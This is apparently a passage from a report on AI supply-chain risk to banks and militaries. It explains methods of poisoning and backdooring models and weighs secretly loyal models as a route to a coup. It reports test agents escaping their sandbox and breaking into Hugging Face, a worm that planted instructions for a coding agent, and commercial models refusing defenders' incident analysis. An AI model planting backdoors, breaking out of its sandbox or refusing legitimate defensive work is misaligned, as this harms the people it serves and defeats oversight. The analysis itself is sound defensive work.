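Different AI models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could affect the result. Running more copies of one model also adds little independent information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation $\rho$ of about 0.68. The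 effective number of independent forecasters among $N$ agents is $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, so ten such agents were worth about 1.4. An intelligence officer who received matching assessments from ten copies of a model would have little more evidence than one assessment provides.

All these experiments concern accidental errors. A second supplier should help more against an outage or a planted backdoor, because tampering with one company's weights does not change the other's. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls different supplier names weak evidence that the models are independent. Companies train on overlapping public data, and some build on the same base model or train on another model's outputs. Poisoned material in the shared data could reach several suppliers' models.

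### When a better model makes everyone worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model works as intended and is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple hiring market and also had lending in mind. Two firms take turns, in random order, to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the second firm must take the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first firm's choice. Its own staff might have spotted someone the algorithm had underrated.

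The theorem assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also assumes that a firm picking second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Then, however good the firms' own staff are, there is some algorithm, more accurate than the staff, that each firm would do better to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people in total if both relied on their staff.

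The result applies to algorithms that are only somewhat better than people. An almost perfect algorithm would be worth sharing, since both firms would then hire the best people available. Kim and colleagues tested the idea by having language models rank real résumés in a simulated job market. Employers got the worst results when they all used one model, as the theory predicts. They got the best results when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

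Applicants had mixed results. In one simulation, twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model, and about 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked people at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Borrowers could be shut out in a similar way if every bank used similar credit models. But when the researchers let applicants choose between job offers, those who found work got jobs they liked more if all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers.

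*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a different hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. These studies cover the drawbacks of sharing a model in ordinary use, but none includes an outage or an attacker, so they cannot show whether sharing is safe.

### The case for one strong supplier

Several suppliers are not automatically safer than one, because some may have poor security. With $p = 2\%$ and $b = 0.3$, two suppliers both fail in about 0.62% of years. A single supplier that spent enough on security to cut its yearly chance of failure to 0.5% would be safer than the pair.

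A large supplier may also learn faster. Meyers compared CrowdStrike's network to "community immunity", because when the company stops an attack on one customer, it learns how to protect all the others. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this argument, and Meyers made it while apologising for an outage that had spread through the same network. Still, the FSB, which has no such interest, accepts that working closely with one provider can sometimes make a firm more resilient.

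The argument is strongest for stolen access. Two suppliers can protect a bank from an outage, because a bank with a working fallback plan loses service only if both fail. But if both hold the bank's confidential data, an intruder needs to break into only one. At least one of the two suppliers in the example fails in about 3.4% of years, compared with 2% for a single supplier of the same quality. An armed force might therefore want two suppliers for routine logistics and only one for its most sensitive intelligence.

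Institutions can also get some of the benefit of diversity while keeping one supplier. The FCA found that some firms responded to the CrowdStrike outage by considering devices with different operating systems, so that a faulty Windows update could not stop everything. CrowdStrike now releases its detection settings to customers in stages, so it can withdraw a bad update before most of them receive it. Gradual release works well against a fault that appears immediately, but it would do little against a backdoor set to activate on a certain date, because every customer could have installed the model by then.

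## How can a backdoor get into a model?

A backdoor links a trigger to a payload, which is the action an attacker wants carried out whenever the trigger appears. An attacker can create that link by changing a model's training data, its weights or the software that comes with them. If the attacker changes only the data or the weights, there is no malicious program to find. The model has instead learned what Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a conditional instruction.

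The methods that give an attacker the most control over a backdoor are usually open to the fewest people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish text that a leading AI company might train on. An attacker who does this cannot be sure what the model will learn from the text. Someone who can edit the weights of the company's model can choose the backdoor precisely, but very few people have that access. This is less of a barrier with open models, because anyone can alter a copy and offer it to others.

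### Planting documents on the public web

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the public internet. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe on that assumption, because poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

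Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share of poisoned documents in the training text matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The usual amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on far more text than the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

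Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a payload of several hundred random tokens. To test whether a model had learned to link the trigger with gibberish, the researchers compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

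The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

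The result also held for a different payload. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, from the public Pythia family, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because developers collect text from more places while the attacker's task stays about the same.

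An attacker on the open web would find this harder than the researchers did, because they put their documents directly into the training set. If a developer's filters removed nine out of ten poisoned pages, the attacker would have to publish 2,500 to get 250 through. That is still a small number for anyone who can automate the writing. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

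The experiment has larger limitations. The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it without further training, but a bank would soon notice a model that produced it. Even the largest model they tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

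### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload and followed it through to a finished agent. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. Using only clean data, they then trained each model to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so the same command could do different things.

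In one version, the trigger was any file path containing "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything. The researchers gave each finished agent 32 tries at every test prompt. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. The success rate for a single try would usually be lower, but a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times.

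The trigger also worked with file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never issued the command and performed about as well as clean ones. An attacker might similarly use a bank's or contractor's name to target only that customer of a popular model, while everyone else would see a normal product.

The backdoor's success rate depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated a conversation in which an agent met the trigger and issued the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if documenting routine software. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent's success rate was 3.2% after the imitation conversations and 92.7% after the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a learned way of responding more easily than it overwrites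 something the model has absorbed as a fact. The prose documents are also harder for developers to filter out.

The 92.7% result took about half a million poisoned documents. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, using a rare string of characters as the trigger instead of a file path. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command on just 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a similar model poisoned at the full rate. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for a backdoor that produced gibberish. Their 250-document result is good evidence that a model's size does not protect it, but it may greatly understate how many documents an attacker would need for a useful payload.

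It is also unclear whether poisoned web pages in the pretraining data could teach a model to write subtle flaws suited to each program it edits, as the coding model does in the scenario of the bank and the contractor. This kind of backdoor would do the most damage in a bank's or a contractor's software, but Hu and colleagues planted only one fixed command and left the question open. If web poisoning could produce such a backdoor, all the developer's customers might be exposed, and so might those of other developers that had collected the same pages.

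### Poisoning the later stages of training

After pretraining, developers train models on smaller, mostly private datasets that their staff and outside contractors can access but the public cannot. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could infiltrate these contractors, though researchers have studied this risk less than the poisoning of web pages.

At this stage too, an attacker's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they adapted through OpenAI's public service. A bank that adapts a supplier's model this way could therefore poison its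 own version by using bad data, without affecting the supplier's other customers.

Adding clean data can even make the poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect alone. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name "Michael".

Attackers have further ways to put a backdoor into an agent, because developers often train agents on records of what other agents saw and did at each step. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three: supplying poisoned records, publishing a base model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the websites or tools that agents use while developers collect the records. In each case, the backdoor made the agent send a user's confidential information to the attacker's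 server.

For the first attack, the researchers trained agents for a simulated online shop on about 4,000 records. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned records, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. This suggests that imperfect screening could still be worthwhile, since removing 20 of the 100 poisoned records would have almost disabled the backdoor. But a developer cannot know how many poisoned records an attacker has supplied. The threshold also varied, and for agents trained to browse the web, the attack needed at least 225 poisoned records to work at all.

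The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who tracked only performance would have seen nothing wrong. Larger models were no safer. With 5% of records poisoned in each case, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on models with 7 to 32 billion.

The third attack requires no access to the training data. Developers often have a capable "teacher" agent carry out tasks, then train a cheaper "student" on records of its work. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or in the output of a tool that the teacher will use. If the teacher follows the instruction, the record of its mistake becomes a training example for the student. In the web experiment, over a thousand poisoned records passed the two automated quality checks required to enter the training set.

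The hidden instruction is an ordinary prompt injection when the teacher reads it. Training then encodes the teacher's response in the student's weights. This raised the rate at which the student obeyed the same instruction from 17% to 100% in the shop experiment and from 41% to 92% in the web experiment. The trigger was the injected text itself, which is much more conspicuous than a file path or a date. The experiments therefore show that training can make an agent reliably obey a known attack, but not that tampered websites can teach a student to respond to an innocuous trigger.

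This route matters to a bank or an army because a developer can honestly collect all its own data and still end up with poisoned records. The damage would usually be limited to agents trained on those records, but if the developer sold one such agent to many institutions, all of them would receive the backdoor.

Coding agents are exposed to the same kinds of attack. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead these agents to run an attacker's code.

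### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can access a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published a technique called Lazarus that does this without retraining, using the model's dormant neurons. A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result, and a dormant neuron rarely activates on ordinary text. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a short payload in a capable agent.

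The researchers reprogrammed these neurons to recognise a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. Because the neurons had contributed so little to the model's normal work, the model behaved as before when the trigger was absent. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the research paper on Lazarus, explains that a neuron counts as dormant only relative to the text used to measure it, and therefore treats the choice of ordinary examples as the most important part of selecting neurons. An attacker who chose these examples badly might overwrite a neuron that matters for some unusual but legitimate task, and users might notice the fault.

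*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example in which a change of date activated an agent's backdoor during a routine task. The agent then downloaded the attacker's code and ran it with whatever permissions the agent already had. A date would also work as a trigger on an isolated military network, but the attacker would need a payload that did not depend on a download.

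To make the edit, an attacker would need a compromised account or access to either the developer's production process or the storage that holds the weights. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents to plant a command in a small model, but someone with access to the weights could plant one by changing a handful of neurons.

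How far a backdoor spreads depends on which copy of the model the attacker edits. An edit to the developer's master copy could reach every customer with the next release, while an edit to the copy on a bank's own server would affect only that bank. A bank that had built its model in-house would be just as exposed to an edit on its own server.

An institution may not be able to remove an inherited backdoor by training the model further on its own clean data. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with base models they had poisoned themselves. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the backdoor in the shop agent still worked more than 90% of the time. The backdoor in the web agent worked every time, even though the researchers had retrained the model on the original dataset with the malicious records removed.

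These were severe cases, because a quarter to a half of the earlier training records were malicious. A backdoor planted with a smaller share of malicious records might be easier to remove, and the German-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted did fade with clean training. But Microsoft reports that Anthropic found several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. An institution therefore cannot assume that adapting a downloaded model has removed any backdoor in it.

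### Tampering with what surrounds the weights

People who download an open model often get a chat template along with the weights. The template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, for example by marking which words come from the user and which from the institution that runs the model. It runs every time someone uses the model.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, planted backdoors by adding fewer than ten lines to this program. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of everything else, including the operator's instructions. The weights stayed as the developer had released them. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the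 trigger was absent.

This attack works because models are good at following instructions, so a model that follows them better might be easier to exploit. It is also unusually easy to carry out, because the attacker needs neither access to the developer nor training equipment and only has to publish an altered file that people will download.

Many institutions could plausibly pick up such a file. Developers typically release the full-size weights, and volunteers compress them to run on cheaper machines. Users therefore often depend on a stranger's copy, and may treat a high download count as a sign that it is safe. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files in the most common format for compressed models on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 collections. One altered file would reach only the people who chose that copy and anyone who used a product built on it. A victim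 who found the problem could also replace the template and keep the weights.

An attacker can also alter the code that defines how the model calculates its answers. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, did this with models that handle both pictures and text. As such a model works through its input $x$, each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents what the model has made of the input so far. Call this list $\phi_i(x)$ at layer $i$. The researchers added a small step to the code at that point:

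$$\tilde{\phi}_i(x) = \phi_i(x) + s\,T(x).$$

Here $T(x)$ is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. Without the trigger, the added term is zero and the model calculates exactly what it did before. The researchers obtained $s$ by comparing the model's average internal states on prompts with and without the idea they wanted to promote. They used the method to alter answers about pictures, make image generators produce harmful content and change the order of search results.

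The model's publisher, or someone who tampered with the published package, would have to insert this code before the model reached its users. The code could then spread because developers often reuse one component, such as the part that turns text into numbers, in several products. A bank's document reader and a defence contractor's image search could contain the same altered component, even if their owners thought the systems were unrelated. Retraining the weights would not remove the added code.

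Attackers who control the hardware may not need to alter any of these files. In principle, a tampered chip or tampered firmware (the low-level software built into a device) could change the weights in a server's memory after the operator has checked the stored copy. It could also change a user's text before it reaches the model. The attacker would need access to the manufacturer, the delivery route or the data centre, and one compromised component could affect every institution whose work ran on it.

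A precise backdoor would still be hard to plant through the hardware. Even the small Lazarus edit replaced whole rows and columns of weights. An attacker would therefore have to write thousands of numbers to the right places, and do it again whenever the operator installed a new version. The attacker could much more easily use the same access to make the model fail or to copy what users type.

### What outsiders, insiders and states could reach

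An outsider has no special access, while an insider works for the developer or one of its contractors. A state can act as either, and it can also use its intelligence services and its power over companies. What each could reach depends on whether the developer keeps the weights private.

| Attacker | Closed commercial model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Web text, user ratings, and pages or tools that data-collecting agents use | The same, plus altered copies with changed weights, templates or code |
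| Insider at the developer | Private training data, weights and code, and through them every customer | The same before release; afterwards, mainly people who install a new version |
| State | All of the above through break-ins, recruited staff or legal pressure, and possibly the hardware | The same, plus influence over developers in its own country that release open models |

The biggest obstacle for an outsider attacking a closed model is lack of information. Hu and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew nothing about the model's design, its later training or the format of its conversations, and the backdoor still worked. But they also assumed that the poisoned documents would get into the training data. A real outsider would not know how many of the documents got in, and could not test the result until the company released the model, perhaps many months later. If the attempt failed,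 the outsider might have to wait for the next model to try again.

Outsiders have none of these problems with a downloaded open model. They can alter it, test the backdoor as often as they like and publish the copy when it works, but they must then persuade the right people to install it. A bank that gets its files directly from the original developer avoids most of this risk, although it would still receive any backdoor already in the developer's release.

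An insider at the developer can poison training data far more precisely. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned records to plant a reliable backdoor in a shop agent, and one person preparing training data might be able to add that many unnoticed. An insider may also know how the company tests its models and can choose a trigger that the tests will miss. Poisoned training data leaves "no obvious fingerprints in the final model", according to Banerjee, so investigators might be unable to tell from the weights alone whether an employee or a stranger on the web planted the backdoor.

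Insiders at a customer can do less than insiders at the supplier. An employee who maintains a bank's own copy of a model could plant a backdoor in that copy, but not in a model that the same supplier provides to a defence contractor.

States can combine these methods. In the SolarWinds attack, Russia's intelligence service broke into the supplier and altered its product. In the scenario of the bank and the contractor, the spies break into the AI company only to learn how it filters its data. They can then poison the open web with much less guesswork, and they never have to alter a file inside the company, where someone might notice the change.

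A state that wanted to attack banks and armed forces together would do best to target the pretraining data or the base model, because a developer's commercial and government versions may share them. Both come early in development, so the backdoor would have to survive all later training.

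## What could a compromised model do, and has it happened?

The harm a backdoor can do depends on what an institution lets the model do. A model that only drafts text can cause harm only if its text misleads someone, whereas an agent with access to a payment system can move money by itself.

### One hidden behaviour in three jobs

Suppose a bank drafts credit reports with a model that someone has trained to favour an invented company, Harrow Shipping, whenever its name appears. When Harrow applies for a $50 million loan, the draft leaves out a lawsuit against the company and describes a fall in its revenue as seasonal. A loan officer still has to read the draft, believe it and sign, and would find the lawsuit by searching the court records. But the bank bought the model so that its officers would not have to read everything, and nothing in the draft shows them where to look.

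If the same model writes code for the bank's loan system, it might find Harrow's name in a table of customers and make the system skip the credit check for anyone with two spaces in a certain address field. Harrow's owners, who planted the backdoor, would fill in their form that way. The flaw is in a file that people can read and test, so a good reviewer has a fair chance of catching it. If the reviewer misses it, the loan system will keep skipping the check for those customers even after the bank changes suppliers.

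An agent that can approve loans and release the money could pay Harrow within seconds of reading the application, before any employee opened the log and without needing to fool anybody. The loss depends on how much the agent can lend without a person's approval. If there is no limit, Harrow can take the $50 million at once. If the limit is $10,000, Harrow has to apply many times, which may attract attention.

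A coding agent writes code and runs it, often with the programmer's passwords. An agent with a backdoor could insert a lasting flaw into a bank's software and steal data on the same day.

### Fraud screening that lets one company's payments through

An attacker needs a way to deliver the trigger, a payload that justifies the effort, and enough time before anyone notices. Fraud screening makes delivery easy. Suppose a bank's screening model gives every payment a risk score from 0 to 1, and staff review anything above 0.8. A backdoored model scores every payment to Harrow at 0.1. The payee's name is part of the payment order, so anyone who pays Harrow delivers the trigger without having to break into the bank. Planting the backdoor would be harder, because fraud models usually learn from payment records rather than web pages. The attacker would probably need an insider at the bank or its supplier.

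This payload is limited because the model can only let through payments that somebody else makes. The attacker still needs customers to defraud or criminal money to launder. Other checks remain, such as account limits and lists of banned names. The receiving bank may also screen the payment, but that will not help if it uses the same compromised model.

How long the scheme lasts depends on the crime. Fraud victims would complain and all name Harrow, so an investigator would soon ask why the filter had passed every payment. People laundering their own money do not complain, so the backdoor would be more useful to them than to a thief.

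Let $q$ be the chance that any one bad payment exposes the scheme. On average, $(1-q)/q$ bad payments go through before one exposes it. That is 99 payments if $q$ is 1%, and nine if $q$ is 10%. A bank could raise $q$ to 10% by having people review a random tenth of all payments, whatever their scores, provided the reviewers recognised the bad ones. A bank that handles a million payments a day would need 100,000 reviews a day.

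The launderer could avoid attention more easily if banks shared the model. If twenty banks used it, Harrow could divide 100 payments among them, and each would see only five. The banks might not notice a pattern unless they compared records.

### An intelligence summary with one actor missing

Suppose a military intelligence agency receives 400 reports a day and uses a model to condense them into two pages. A hostile government has planted a backdoor that makes the model leave out any mention of one of that government's missile brigades. The agency triggers the backdoor itself whenever it gives the model a report about the brigade, so the attacker does not have to.

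A backdoor that makes a model leave out information is useful to an attacker because omissions are hard to notice. An analyst can check a false statement against its source, but would notice a missing brigade only by reading the original reports or already expecting to see it. Banerjee and Aarne list related possibilities, including systems that consistently underestimate an enemy's capabilities and autonomous weapons that avoid targets with a particular visual marking.

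If the model never mentioned the brigade, analysts who follow it would notice. The attacker would do better to have the model omit the brigade only when reports describe it leaving its base. The model would then have to recognise a situation rather than a name. This is not far-fetched, since Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights to respond to a kind of situation, but their models advised users rather than summarising reports.

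The hostile government may need the backdoor only once, whereas the launderer wants to use it many times. But the backdoor must still work when the government needs it, perhaps years after the attacker planted it. By then the brigade may have a new name, or the agency may have a new model. The Pentagon's move away from Claude in 2026, for example, would have made a backdoor in that model nearly useless. The attacker also could not see whether the backdoor was working inside a classified network, and a government planning an invasion would be rash to count on it.

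### What a disconnected network stops

Cutting a network off from the internet blocks any payload that needs a connection. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned tried to download a script from the attacker's website, and those of Boisvert and colleagues sent confidential data to the attacker's server. Both attempts would fail on a disconnected network, and the attacker could not send new instructions or collect stolen files.

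A backdoor already in the weights can still work without an outside connection. It could make the model delete a file, put a flaw in a program or write a misleading summary, such as one that omits a missile brigade.

Most disconnected networks also have to import software, documents and new models. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, could spread on USB drives and reach machines without an internet connection. If a network is only partly cut off, each permitted service is also a possible way out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet but let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory. From 8 July, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get online. A network with no physical link to the outside could not have failed in this way.

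### Could secretly loyal models help someone seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much larger payload, the overthrow of a government. A coup plotter today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running, and can be stopped if they refuse. If armed forces gave enough of their work to AI, a plotter would need far fewer people to cooperate.

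The plotter might be an executive at an AI company who secretly makes a model loyal to himself. If the company uses that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could pass from each model to its successor. Armed forces might eventually test a descendant of the first model, find nothing wrong, and install it in weapons and command systems. During the coup, those systems would serve the executive instead of their commanders.

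The researchers also describe two ways of seizing power that need no secret loyalty. A head of state could openly replace soldiers with machines that obey only him, or a small group could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

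One objection is that current AI is not capable enough. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, accepts that these attacks could be catastrophic only with much more capable AI than today's. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) sets out three conditions that must hold together: the model is loyal, it can conceal its loyalty, and it has the abilities and access to do great harm. Banerjee thinks all three are likely within the next few years. Armed forces control part of the third condition, because they decide which systems can act without a person.

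Researchers also disagree about how hard it would be to create a broad loyalty. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that it is probably harder than planting a backdoor, because the model must learn who the principal is, work out what would help them, and apply this in new situations. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party is and roughly what it wants, so a short instruction to serve the party might be enough. This is a good argument that a model could understand the task, but it does not establish that the loyalty would stay hidden from testers or survive further training, which Banerjee thinks an attacker would need it to do.

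A coup would not require a model to remember its principal from one day to the next, because the same weights could produce the same disposition every time someone ran them. A comment on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* questions whether "loyalty" is the right word for such a disposition, since language models lack the continuity of a human life.

Banerjee takes the threat seriously but thinks secret loyalties would be easier to defend against than harmful goals that models develop by accident. A model could plausibly be loyal to only a few people, groups or states, so testers could check for each one. Models from different companies would probably not share a loyalty, so one company's model could help to check another's. This second advantage is weaker against a state, which could try to plant the same loyalty in two companies' models if it had people inside both. Banerjee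 expects several states to have secret access to leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

Using several suppliers would make a coup harder, because a plotter who had corrupted one company's models would control only some of the systems. A coup could still succeed, since a small part of an army can be enough if the rest does not intervene. So far, experiments have shown only narrow loyalties in fairly small models, and the rest of the argument is a forecast.

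### The public record

None of the studies, court records and official reports discussed so far documents a confirmed backdoor with a trigger in a model that a bank or an armed force was using. Banerjee and Aarne describe one real attack on a model's training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety guardrails. One person working alone had therefore influenced a prominent model through text on the open web, though the attack did not turn the model against its users.

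The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. As Banerjee points out, victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it, and attackers have no reason to. A bank might also mistake a backdoor's effects for ordinary errors. But there may have been no cases because attackers had easier options. The intruders in the two 2026 break-ins described below used stolen or exposed passwords and ordinary software flaws.

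### Political words and insecure code

The closest thing to a trigger in a widely available model came to light in November 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have caused the effect.

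The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and added details that should have made no difference, such as who the code was for or where the customer was based. They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, which produced 30,250 responses. Another language model checked the code for vulnerabilities, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 responses that a person had also graded.

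Without the trigger words, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the model was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

The Tibet figure could be due to chance. Each combination had only 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the usual rate would give. If the baseline also came from 250 responses and all the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, and CrowdStrike made more than a hundred comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing because the words that lowered security shared a political theme.

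In one example, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for code to process PayPal payments, and the model wrote a secure program. When the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code and handled users' data unsafely. It still described the result as following PayPal's best practices.

This counts as a backdoor only if someone intended it. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general, including bad code. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the finding alongside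 Grok's tendency to consult Musk's views, which xAI said was unintended.

The flaws are crude, which supports the view that they were accidental. Some of the code in the PayPal example would not run, and a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would have avoided such an obvious fault.

### A worm aimed at coding tools

In June 2026, attackers targeted the tools around AI models rather than the models. The Miasma worm steals developers' passwords and access keys and can use them to infect more software projects. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026), an analysis from the security company StepSecurity, describes how the attackers used a contributor's stolen account to add five files to a Microsoft project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

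One file contained a program that stole passwords. The other four were settings files that made coding tools run it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, two AI coding tools, would run it automatically when a developer started a session in the project. For Cursor, a third AI tool, the attackers wrote an instruction telling the AI agent that the program was a necessary part of setup. The fourth settings file worked in an ordinary code editor without AI. A bank's programmers could therefore have had their passwords stolen while using a model that nobody had tampered with.

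On 5 June GitHub's automated systems disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Kurmi documents malicious files in only one of them. But another held the official tool for installing programs on one of Microsoft's cloud services, and developers' automated installations failed when it disappeared. Microsoft first told developers that the repository had violated GitHub's policies, then 12 minutes later called the problem an "internal management issue". The most immediate damage came from the emergency response, and the same might happen if many banks switched off a suspect model on the same day.

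### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had broken into part of the platform's infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a set of hacking problems, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The agents got out of the test environment through the flaw in Artifactory, guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and broke in to get them.

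The intruders uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run their code. They then stole passwords and access keys and moved on to other internal systems. Hugging Face found that they had reached some internal datasets, but found no evidence that they had altered the public models. An intruder able to replace those models could have given backdoored copies to banks and defence contractors that trust the site and download models from it.

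The agents had more time than they should have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier round of the same tests, but staff decided they did not need to stop the run. The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July.

When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with AI, the first commercial models it used refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. A bank that relied entirely on a supplier's model could face the same refusals during an attack.

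### Harm without an outside attacker

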